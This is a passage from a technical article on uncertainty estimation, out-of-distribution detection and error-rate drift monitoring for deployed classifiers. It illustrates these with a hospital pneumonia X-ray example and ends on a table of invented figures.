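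Ulmer and Cinà's main condition is that, in the region where each network ends up, every logit responds to every input value. The condition fails when a boundary between two classes runs parallel to the direction in which the input grows. They expect this to be uncommon, and about 6% of the points violated the condition in one network they plotted. They also trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points. A single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large areas of constant uncertainty stretching away from the data. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ, showed much less of this.

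### Why members agree on less extreme inputs

Ensemble members learn from the same images and have the same architecture, so they can also learn the same shortcut. This is a more common cause of confident mistakes on X-rays from a new scanner. The theorems above do not explain most of those mistakes, because the X-rays are not 20 times as far from the origin as the training images.

Suppose the hospital used a portable scanner mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds, many of whom had pneumonia. If the scanner left a mark at the edge of each image, all five members could learn to associate the mark with pneumonia. When the hospital later uses the scanner for healthier patients, the members may all wrongly predict pneumonia. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that members that reach very similar solutions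 produce low uncertainty even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

One ensemble method in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues saves computing time by sharing most of the network among its ten members and training only a separate last layer for each. On CIFAR-10, its uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for both near and far shifts. Ten separately trained networks reached 0.90 and 0.93, respectively.

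Ensemble members can also agree on an unfamiliar input because of the task they learned. A classifier only has to learn whatever separates its training classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may label it confidently. The researchers tested 14 ImageNet models with scores computed from the logits, such as softmax confidence and entropy, and found an average miss rate of over 60%. For photographs of striped textures, the uncertainty looked the same as for familiar images. These were single models, but ensemble members learn the same task and can share the problem.

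More training data does not necessarily make epistemic uncertainty better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Epistemic uncertainty reflects the range of models that remain plausible given the data, and Li and colleagues argue that this range narrows as the data grow. With unlimited data, only one model would remain plausible, so epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones. They conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not measure unfamiliarity.

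They illustrated this by training a linear layer to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using fixed features from a network trained on ImageNet. They estimated the range of plausible weights for that layer with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the best weights. As they added training images, the range shrank and the detection of unfamiliar images got worse, approaching that of a single model with no epistemic uncertainty.

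This experiment used a single linear layer, not an ensemble. In a linear layer, the same few weights determine the predictions for all inputs, so data from one region also determine the predictions everywhere else. Large networks are more flexible, so the members of an ensemble could fit any number of adult X-rays equally well and still disagree on children's X-rays. Disagreement can therefore disappear even when the model has seen nothing like the new input, but it does not have to.

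Tangsali and colleagues note that neither dropout nor an ensemble explicitly compares an input with the training data. This underlies all of the causes above. Both methods rely on predictions differing wherever training data are missing, and a team has to test whether they do.

### Tests on photographs

Ensembles often do give higher uncertainty on unfamiliar images. Hofman and colleagues measured how well the epistemic uncertainty from 23 methods separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The table gives the AUROC for some of these methods, averaged over three runs. SNGP and DDU are distance-aware methods, designed to make uncertainty depend on how far an input is from the training data.

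| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |

The ensemble beat the single network in every column. Its gain on ImageNet was much larger for far shifts than for near ones, but on CIFAR-10 it was larger for near shifts. Dropout was about as good as the single network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10. These results support using ensembles but give little reason to choose dropout for this purpose.

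The far shifts in this benchmark are ordinary photographs with the same range of pixel values as the training images. They are not far away in the sense that Hein and colleagues use, so the ensemble's success does not contradict their theorem. The success is also only partial, since an AUROC of 0.82 means that the ensemble rates the familiar image as more uncertain in 18% of random pairs of one familiar and one shifted image.

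The ImageNet result may also understate what an ensemble can do. To save training time, all the members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only because of randomness in later training. The CIFAR-10 members started from different random weights.

The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble but measures their disagreement differently. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. Its epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of any prediction within those limits. This improved all four results without further training. Some of the ensemble's misses therefore come from using mutual information to measure disagreement, not from a lack of disagreement among the members.

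### Tests on engineering models

Models that predict a number have no softmax to hide growing differences between ensemble members. If five members continue as straight lines with different slopes, their predictions move further apart as inputs get further from the training data. Disagreement should therefore be more useful for these models than for classifiers, at least when inputs fall outside the training range.

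Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, tested this on turbulence closures, which are formulas used when simulating turbulent motion directly would take too much computation. They trained small ReLU networks to reproduce a known closure with two inputs, so they could calculate the correct answer even outside the training range. They compared a 40-member ensemble, dropout, a network with a learned distribution over its weights, and a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process predicts from an input's similarity to the training points, and its uncertainty grows as that similarity falls.

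The ensemble had the best negative log-likelihood in both tests outside the training range. This measure penalises errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty, and uncertainty that is larger than necessary. The Gaussian process was the most accurate, but the computation needed to train it rises with the cube of the number of training points. Dropout was the least accurate of the four. Grogan and colleagues list a dropout rate of only 0.1%, so their dropout result may not apply at the usual, much higher rates.

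Tangsali and colleagues studied a larger problem, training networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, which engineers would otherwise calculate with slow simulations. All the training cars were fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the rear. The researchers tested the networks on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a fairly similar rear, and 100 estates, whose rear is much blunter. The three methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout with 20 passes, and a network with its last layer replaced by a Gaussian process.

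| | Ensemble | Dropout | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, notchbacks against fastbacks | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| AUROC, estates against fastbacks | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Rise in pressure error on estates | 35% | 18% | 24% |
| Rise in pressure uncertainty on estates | 11% | 3% | 4% |

None of the methods could reliably distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks. The ensemble identified most estates as unfamiliar and was much better at this than dropout. But its uncertainty rose less than a third as much as its error, so an engineer who looked only at the size of the uncertainty would have underestimated how much worse the predictions had become.

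The ensemble did not flag the unfamiliar notchbacks because its uncertainty on them stayed low. This did little harm, since its pressure error was only about 4% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks.

### Calibration when the inputs change

An uncertainty estimate can rank cases well and still be too high or too low. It is calibrated if errors are as large or as frequent as it implies. For a model that predicts numbers, about 95% of the correct values should fall inside its 95% intervals.

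The ensemble of car models was badly calibrated at first, and its 95% intervals contained only 68% of the correct values for fastbacks. Tangsali and colleagues used 100 separate fastbacks to work out a correction, which multiplied the uncertainties by 2.6 to 3.4, depending on the quantity. Coverage on new fastbacks rose to 95.4%. With the same factors, it was 94.7% on both notchbacks and estates. Dropout's coverage was initially 51%. After its own correction, it reached 94.8% on fastbacks, 93.3% on notchbacks and 92.9% on estates.

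The ensemble stayed almost perfectly calibrated on estates by this measure, even though its error grew faster than its uncertainty. One likely reason is that coverage counts every point on the surface equally, however far its value falls outside the interval, whereas the pressure error gives much more weight to the largest mistakes. A team that cares about rare, large errors should not rely on coverage alone.

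Calibration held up less well in a second test, on airflow around wings. The test used angles between the wing and the oncoming air that were just outside the range in the training data. Tangsali and colleagues did not train an ensemble for this test. After calibration on familiar angles, typical errors at the new angles were about twice as large as dropout's uncertainty implied, and almost five times as large as the Gaussian process's uncertainty implied. A single correction factor cannot fix this, because it multiplies the uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally. The good result for the ensemble of car models shows that calibration can survive a change in the inputs, but a team cannot count on this for other changes.

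### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to train the network to give all classes equal probability on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues used noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random. They searched near each noise image for the version on which the network was most confident, and trained on that version. They report much lower confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated collections, with little change in accuracy on the original task.

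The benefit of training on outliers depends on which outliers are used. Li and colleagues used a collection of real photographs as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. This improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Accuracy on altered images of familiar objects was also more than 10% lower than with normal training. The classifier had learned to be unsure about many images that it could otherwise have labelled correctly. Training on outliers also doesn't remove the problem of high confidence far from the training data. In an example with artificial data, Rashid and colleagues show confidence falling at first and then becoming high again further out.

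A second remedy adds a class for "none of the above". Rashid and colleagues calculate its logit from the squares of the features, with positive weights, while the ordinary logits use the features themselves, so at a large enough distance the extra class has the largest logit. Suppose the logit for "no pneumonia" is 0.7 times the distance, the logit for "pneumonia" is zero, and the logit for the extra class is 0.05 times the distance squared. At distance 1, the logits for "no pneumonia" and the extra class are 0.7 and 0.05. At distance 20, they are 14 and 20, which gives the extra class a probability of more than 0.99.

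Rashid and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, under conditions similar to those of Hein and colleagues, the extra class scores highest far from the training data in almost any direction. The proof does not cover inputs close to the training data, which may include a child's X-ray or a new disease. For these, the method again depends on training outliers. Li and colleagues show how an ordinary extra class can fail. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

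Distance-aware models are designed to solve the problem through the structure of the network. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose logits depend on closeness to the training points, gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. SNGP applies a similar idea to deep networks by limiting how strongly each layer can stretch distances and using a Gaussian process as the last layer. DDU applies a similar limit and measures how common an image's features are among the training images, so its measure is close to a familiarity score.

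The results are mixed. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, SNGP did worse than a single ordinary network in all four columns. DDU did slightly better than the ensemble on far shifts from CIFAR-10, but much worse on near shifts from ImageNet. Tangsali and colleagues explain that such methods can fail when the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a training input, because the last layer then has no distance to measure. Their Gaussian process was poor at detecting new body styles, but it reached an AUROC of 0.91 at unfamiliar wing angles, compared with 0.77 for dropout.

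Training the members to differ more has not clearly helped either. Hofman and colleagues tested a method that makes the members' weights as large as possible while still fitting the training data, hoping that their predictions would diverge on other inputs. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.879 on near shifts and 0.914 on far shifts, slightly below the ordinary ensemble.

### How much low uncertainty is worth on an unfamiliar input

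Predictive uncertainty is useful on familiar data. In the same benchmark, Hofman and colleagues removed the images with the highest uncertainty under each method and measured accuracy on the rest. Averaged over all rejection rates, accuracy on ImageNet was 92.7% for a single network and 93.5% for the ensemble. A hospital can run the same test on its own X-rays.

That figure does not apply to an image with black and white reversed, because none of the 1,000 images resembled it. The classifier's confidence may still be 0.98, but the hospital has never tested whether high confidence means high accuracy on such images. Low uncertainty that has been validated only on familiar data is weak evidence that a prediction on unfamiliar data is correct.

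Low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input is not evidence that the prediction is wrong. Models often generalise to inputs they have not seen, as the car models did with notchbacks. Li and colleagues point out that convolutional networks and common training methods are designed to keep predictions stable when an image changes in ways that do not affect the answer. A classifier that remains confident on a slightly sharper X-ray from the new scanner may be working as intended.

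## Tracking recent errors when labels are late or incomplete

When a classifier is confidently wrong about an ordinary-looking X-ray, the mistake shows up in the recent error rate once the correct diagnosis arrives, but not in measures of familiarity or predictive uncertainty.

### The error rate in a sliding window

A sliding window holds the latest w labelled cases and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. If e of the w predictions were wrong, the recent error rate is e / w. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is

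SE = √(p(1 − p) / w)

where p is the true error rate. Suppose the pneumonia classifier had an error rate of 5% when the hospital approved it, and it got 16 of the latest 200 labelled X-rays wrong. That is 8%, which sounds like a clear deterioration. But with p = 0.05 and w = 200, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so 8% is only about two standard errors above the baseline. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% would make 16 or more mistakes in about 4% of such windows. If the hospital filled a new window every week, it would see this about twice a year with nothing wrong.

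The formula treats errors as independent. If the window contains several X-rays of the same patient, or a run of images from one badly adjusted machine, errors cluster and the real variation is larger than the formula gives.

A longer window reduces chance variation but keeps old cases in the average for longer. The table shows both effects for a hospital that raises an alarm when the observed error rate reaches three standard errors above 5%. The last column assumes that the error rate jumps from 5% to 10% and that errors then occur at exactly that rate.

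| Window | Alarm level | Labelled cases until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.2% | Average never reaches the level |
| 200 | 9.6% | 185 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 414 |
| 5,000 | 5.9% | 925 |

A window of 5,000 can reveal a lasting rise to 7%, which a window of 200 would usually miss. But the longer window takes five times as long to reveal the doubling. A hospital that worries about both could run a short and a long window together.

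### Three alarm rules

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, needs no window length. After the i-th labelled case, it calculates the error rate p_i over all cases since monitoring began, and the standard error s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i) / i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, and uses them to set two levels:

- Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min
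- Alarm: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min

After a warning, the team starts saving cases so that it can train a replacement if an alarm follows. Suppose the lowest point comes after 1,000 cases, with an error rate of 5%. The warning level is then 6.4% and the alarm level 7.1%. If the true error rate doubles at that point, the warning comes after about 160 more cases and the alarm after about 390. If the doubling comes after 10,000 cases instead, the alarm takes about 960 more cases, because the earlier cases, with their lower error rate, still count.

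DDM is also prone to false alarms at the start. A classifier with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of getting its first 30 cases right. If monitoring starts at that point, p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next mistake triggers an alarm.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, discards old cases once they no longer match the new ones. It tries different ways of cutting its window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁, and compares the average error in each. It reports a change and drops the older part if the averages differ by more than

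ε = √(ln(4n / δ) / 2m), with n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. A smaller δ means fewer false alarms. With the common default of δ = 0.002 and 1,000 cases in each part, the error rates must differ by 12 percentage points for ADWIN to detect a change. A refined formula that uses the observed variance lowers this to about 9 points if the older error rate is 5%. ADWIN can therefore miss small changes. It accepts any values within a fixed range, whereas DDM needs predictions that are either right or wrong.

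Both rules assume independent cases, and neither limits the chance of a false alarm over years of use. In ADWIN, δ limits it only at each step. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that does limit it, however often the hospital looks at the results. The hospital first decides how much deterioration it will tolerate. Then it proceeds as follows:

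1. Use labelled cases from before deployment, which the model did not train on, to calculate an upper confidence bound U on the original error rate.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower confidence bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment.
3. Issue a warning as soon as L_t is greater than U plus the tolerance.

For example, 5,000 earlier cases with a 5% error rate give an upper bound of about 6.9% at 97.5% confidence, using a standard formula. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the hospital issues a warning when L_t exceeds 8.9%.

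L_t is a time-uniform bound, so its stated confidence covers all sample sizes at once, whereas an ordinary confidence bound is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance. If U and L_t each have a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if monitoring never stops. The proof requires independent cases and a measure of error with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. It makes no assumption about the kind of change, and the data may keep changing throughout.

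L_t responds slowly to a recent rise in errors because it describes the average since deployment. If the error rate jumps to 15% after 10,000 cases at 5%, the average passes 8.9% only after about 6,400 more cases, and L_t passes it later. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and responding to the first one that issues a warning. The hospital then has to judge the system by its average time to a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also treats fast detection as a goal alongside the control of false alarms.

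### Late labels

All three rules depend on labels, so their alarms are delayed when labels arrive late. Suppose the hospital labels 50 cases a day but each diagnosis takes six weeks. The 185-case delay in the table then becomes four days plus six weeks, and the hospital acts on more than 2,000 predictions before the alarm.

Late labels can also distort the error rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays taken in one week show pneumonia. The classifier misses 20 of them and wrongly reports pneumonia on 40 of the other 800, so its error rate is 6%. Doctors confirm pneumonia quickly, but they usually record a patient as healthy only after several weeks without a return visit. After ten days, the hospital might have labels for 180 patients with pneumonia, 18 of whom the classifier missed, and for 80 healthy patients, 4 of whom it wrongly reported as having pneumonia. The error rate among these 260 patients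 is 8.5%, although the classifier has not changed.

The hospital can avoid this by grouping cases by prediction date and comparing groups of the same age. For example, it could compare this week's ten-day figure with the ten-day figures for earlier weeks. It could also wait until nearly all the labels have arrived. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test allows for labels that arrive late or in batches, but it tracks the error rate of whichever cases have labels, so it does not correct the distortion.

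### Labels for flagged cases only

Some cases never get labelled. If radiologists read only the X-rays that the classifier is uncertain about, the hospital learns the correct answer mainly for difficult cases. It can correct for this by having radiologists also label an audit sample, a set of X-rays drawn at random from all cases.

Suppose the classifier processes 1,000 X-rays and is uncertain about 200. Radiologists review all 200 and find 40 errors. They also audit 80 of the other 800, chosen at random, and find 4 errors. Each audited case represents ten of the 800, because each had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen.

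| Group | Cases | Labelled | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 200 | 200 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Other | 800 | 80 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 44 | | 80 |

Pooling the labelled cases gives 44 errors in 280, or 15.7%. Weighting each case by one divided by its chance of receiving a label gives an estimated 80 errors in 1,000, or 8%.

The pooled rate can also change when the classifier has not. If the radiologists audited 160 cases and found 8 errors, the pooled rate would fall to 13.3%. The weight would drop to five, so the weighted rate would stay at 8%. A hospital that tracked the pooled rate might mistake the effect of a larger audit for an improvement in the classifier.

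Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. One more error in the audit of 80 would raise the weighted rate by one percentage point. The standard error is about 1.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 12%. Auditing 160 cases would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points.

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas can use weighted errors because they still have a fixed maximum. That maximum is 10 instead of 1, so the test needs more cases to reach the same confidence. Weighting cannot help with cases that have no chance of receiving a label, so if radiologists never audit X-rays taken at night, the estimate does not cover those X-rays.

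### Dropout uncertainty as a substitute for labels

Audits take up radiologists' time, so researchers have looked for quantities that rise with the error rate but need no labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tests for a harmful rise in error by tracking live cases that exceed a threshold. Another approach uses the classifier's own uncertainty. Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, call their version Uncertainty Drift Detection. It needs a network trained with dropout and a stream of unlabelled cases:

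1. Run Monte Carlo dropout on each new case, with 50 passes for a classifier or 100 for a model that predicts a number.
2. Calculate the entropy of the average prediction, or the variance for a number.
3. Pass this value to ADWIN in place of the error.
4. When ADWIN reports a change, request labels for the most recent cases.
5. Retrain the network on the original data and the newly labelled cases.

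Baier and colleagues first tried this method on two artificial data sets with known changes. The method detected every change in the correct answers, after an average of 133 cases on one set and 247 on the other, and raised no false alarms. A detector that ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the inputs needed only 66 and 50 cases, but it raised 17 and 11 false alarms, partly because it also responded to changes that did not affect the answers. However, they created all these changes by altering the distribution of some input features, so the results apply only to concept drift that also shows in the inputs.

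They then used ten real data sets, including electricity prices, flying insects and network attacks. Nobody knows exactly when these data changed, so the researchers measured how well the network predicted after retraining. Each strategy that worked with limited labels retrained the same number of times. Retraining after a rise in uncertainty gave the best result on nine data sets and tied with input monitoring on the tenth.

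On the electricity data, retraining when uncertainty rose gave a Matthews correlation of 0.436, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Retraining at random times gave 0.372. Using ADWIN on the true errors gave 0.471, but it required every label and led to 45 retrainings, compared with 13 for the uncertainty method. On the air quality data, the uncertainty method was only slightly better than never retraining, and every other strategy was worse than never retraining, including the one with all the labels. These results show that rising uncertainty was often a good time to retrain, but they don't show how many of the alarms were correct.

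The method also needs tuning. Baier and colleagues adjusted ADWIN until it detected one change in a validation period covering 10% of each stream. A hospital could not rely on this approach if no change occurred during its validation period.

Uncertainty can stay low on unfamiliar images, and the method would then miss the change. Baier and colleagues also acknowledge that it cannot detect when the correct answers change but the inputs stay the same. They assume this is rare in practice, but a new reporting standard in a radiology department can cause such a change.

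### Prediction intervals as a substitute for labels

For models that predict a number, a wider prediction interval may indicate larger errors. Mougan and Nielsen (2022), in *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, build intervals for any regression model from its labelled training data:

1. Draw many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and fit a model to each.
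2. Measure how much these models' predictions differ for a new case.
3. Estimate the remaining error from the training data, giving extra weight to cases left out of each sample if the model overfits.
4. Combine the two into an interval, and follow the uncertainty over a rolling window of 50 unlabelled cases.

Only the second step depends on the new case. The remaining error is a single estimate for all cases, so the interval widens only when the models' predictions differ more.

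Mougan and Nielsen tested the method on eight data sets, including ones on bicycle hire and concrete strength. They sorted each set by one feature, trained a model on the middle third, and checked how closely the uncertainty followed the true squared error across the whole range. They put both on a common scale before comparing them, so the test shows whether the uncertainty rises and falls with the error, but not whether the uncertainty is the right size.

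The table gives the average gap between the two in the outer thirds. A smaller gap is better. The comparison method is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic on the inputs.

| Model | Prediction intervals | Kolmogorov-Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Decision tree | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Neural network | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.50 |

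The intervals did better for most kinds of model, but usually by a small margin compared with the variation between data sets. They did much worse for random forests. Mougan and Nielsen describe that result as on par with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is hard to reconcile with the figures.

A more useful result helps identify the cause of an alarm. The researchers trained a second model to predict the uncertainty from the inputs, then measured how much each input contributed to the prediction. In a test with house prices, they shifted the living area, the basement area and a column of random noise. Input tests responded to all three, whereas the second model gave little weight to the noise. Staff could rank inputs this way to decide which to investigate.

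The intervals use only old labels. If house prices rise by 20% while the houses on the market stay the same, the intervals keep their old width and the monitor raises no alert.

### Training models to disagree

The members of an ordinary ensemble may agree on unfamiliar inputs because they learned the same shortcut. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method that searches for disagreement instead. Detectron needs the deployed classifier, its labelled training data, a small batch of new unlabelled cases and a batch of familiar cases that the classifier did not train on.

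1. Train a new classifier of the same type to give the correct answers on the training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the new batch.
2. Train further classifiers to contradict it on the new cases where none has succeeded so far.
3. Record the share of new cases on which at least one of them disagrees with the deployed classifier.
4. Repeat the procedure with the familiar batch, and raise an alarm if disagreement is significantly higher on the new one.

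Agreement on the training data takes priority. With 20 new X-rays, each disagreement has a weight of 1/21, so all 20 together count for less than one training image. If the training data determine how to read the new X-rays, the new classifiers can't contradict the deployed one without making mistakes on the training data. If, for example, they disagree with it on 12 of 20 X-rays from the new scanner but on only 3 of 20 from the old one, the training data determine the answers less firmly for the new scanner.

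Open answers may still be correct, because the deployed classifier may have learned the right rule. The result also depends on the type of model, since a very flexible one can disagree on almost any new data.

### A flaw in the disagreement objective

Detectron cannot maximise the number of disagreements directly, because that number changes in jumps and neural networks learn from smooth changes. It minimises a loss instead. On a new case, the loss asks the new classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the classes that the deployed classifier did not choose:

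loss = −(1 / (K − 1)) × Σ log q_c, summed over those classes

K is the number of classes, and q_c is the probability the new classifier assigns to class c. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proves that this objective is inconsistent when there are more than two classes, meaning that minimising it can fail to produce the most disagreement even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

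The problem arises for inputs that occur in both the training data and the new data. Suppose a classifier chooses among five grades of severity, and for one kind of X-ray the loss puts twice as much weight on disagreeing with the deployed classifier as on agreeing with it. The new classifier should then disagree, but its loss is lowest when it gives the deployed classifier's answer a probability of 1/3 and each of the other four grades 1/6. The deployed classifier's answer still has the highest probability, so the two classifiers agree.

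Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − q_f), where q_f is the probability given to the deployed classifier's answer. The loss penalises only that probability, regardless of how the rest is divided among the other classes. They tested it within Detectron on heart disease records with five grades of severity, repeating each experiment 500 times. With 10 new patients, the AUROC for separating shifted from unshifted batches was 0.821 with Detectron's original loss and 0.908 with the new one. With 20 patients it rose from 0.913 to 0.984, and with 50 both losses gave almost perfect results. The two losses are identical when there are only two classes, so the change makes no difference for a classifier that only distinguishes pneumonia from no pneumonia.

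They also give a proof that the repaired objective is consistent, but the example above seems to contradict it. The new loss is lowest when q_f is 1/3, however the remaining 2/3 is divided. If the other four grades again get 1/6 each, the classifiers still agree. Counting any q_f below 1/2 as disagreement would fix this. The measured improvement does not depend on the proof, although it comes from a single data set.

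### Disagreement without retraining

Detectron trains new classifiers for every check and needs the training data each time, which may be impractical or conflict with privacy rules. D3M, the method that Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed, avoids both. Its network has a last layer that outputs a range of plausible logits instead of a single value for each class. After training, the steps are:

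1. Draw a batch of familiar cases that the network did not train on.
2. Sample many alternative sets of predictions for the batch, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual answers.
3. Repeat this for many familiar batches to learn the normal range of that highest rate.
4. Do the same for a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if its rate is above, for example, 90% of the familiar ones.

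Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other methods on three changes known to make classifiers worse. The heart disease records and the Camelyon17 tissue images came from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives the share of harmful shifts detected with 10 and 50 new cases, at a false-alarm level of 10%.

| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
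|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift test on softmax outputs | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Classifier for old against new | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

The two disagreement methods had a large advantage on Camelyon17 with only 10 images, but with 50 heart patients, the classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones did better than either. D3M's results varied a lot between runs. With 20 heart patients, it detected 25% of shifts on average, fewer than with 10, and the standard deviation was 28 points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and leave users to choose a suitable batch size.

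Another test of D3M used models that predicted from hospital records which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 remained about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. The performance of a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 fell when other age groups were added, and D3M detected the change. A hospital would want this behaviour, since the change over time needed no action.

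D3M can fail even with unlimited new cases if the original classifier is poor, because plausible alternatives may already disagree with it on familiar data as much as they ever will on new data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance of detecting a harmful shift is then of the same order as the false-alarm rate. D3M's sampling step also picks each answer at random according to the class probabilities, so an influx of ambiguous X-rays can raise the disagreement rate even if the network has seen many like them.

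### Concept drift behind unchanged inputs

The theory behind both disagreement methods assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Ginsberg and colleagues note that a monitor without labels can identify only covariate shift.

Suppose the radiology department's new reporting standard changes the labels of 50 of every 1,000 X-rays from normal to pneumonia, and the classifier still confidently calls all 50 normal. In the audit example, its error rate rises from 8% to 13%, but dropout uncertainty, Detectron and D3M give the same results as before.

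Reviewing the 200 uncertain cases does not help either, because the 50 X-rays are not among them, so radiologists would still find 40 errors. But in the audit of 80 other cases, they would now find about 9 errors instead of 4. At the old error rate, 9 or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

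## What to do when the signals disagree

Familiarity and predictive uncertainty describe a single case, while the recent error rate describes the classifier over many cases. A hospital that uses all three has to interpret each X-ray's two scores in light of the classifier's recent error rate. If each signal has two levels, there are eight possible combinations.

In the table, one threshold separates familiar from unfamiliar X-rays and another separates low from high uncertainty. "Recent errors" are the classifier's errors on the X-rays it handles automatically, estimated from an audit sample. They are stable if their rate differs from its usual level by no more than chance would explain. The actions are untested examples.

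| Input | Uncertainty | Recent errors | Likely causes | Check that separates them | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Low | Stable | Normal operation, or a new problem whose labels have not arrived | Compare the date of the newest labels with the dates of known changes | Act on the prediction and keep auditing |
| Familiar | Low | Rising | Concept drift, or a fault in the data or labels | Have radiologists re-read recent errors without seeing earlier answers | Audit more of these cases and find out when the errors began |
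| Familiar | High | Stable | Ambiguous cases, or a familiar kind of case that the model handles badly | See whether radiologists agree with one another | Defer |
| Familiar | High | Rising | Prevalence shift, or concept drift | Compare the disease frequency with its earlier level | Defer, and audit low-uncertainty cases too |
| Unfamiliar | Low | Stable | A harmless change, or confident mistakes too few or too recent to show | Label a sample of exactly these cases | Defer until the sample is large enough |
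| Unfamiliar | Low | Rising | Confident mistakes on a new kind of input, or a separate problem with familiar cases | Compare error rates for familiar and unfamiliar cases | Defer all unfamiliar cases and prepare a check of the model |
| Unfamiliar | High | Stable | Deferral is removing the errors, or the model is unsure but right | Compare the model's unused predictions with the final diagnoses | Keep deferring, and count the deferrals |
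| Unfamiliar | High | Rising | A change that also causes errors on cases the model is sure about | Look for errors among confident predictions from the same scanner or ward | Defer more cases from that source |

### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose the hospital sorts 10,000 X-rays into four groups and later learns the correct answer for every one. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Group | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
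|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, low uncertainty | 7,600 | 2% | 152 |
| Familiar, high uncertainty | 1,900 | 20% | 380 |
| Unfamiliar, low uncertainty | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| Unfamiliar, high uncertainty | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| All | 10,000 | 6.6% | 657 |

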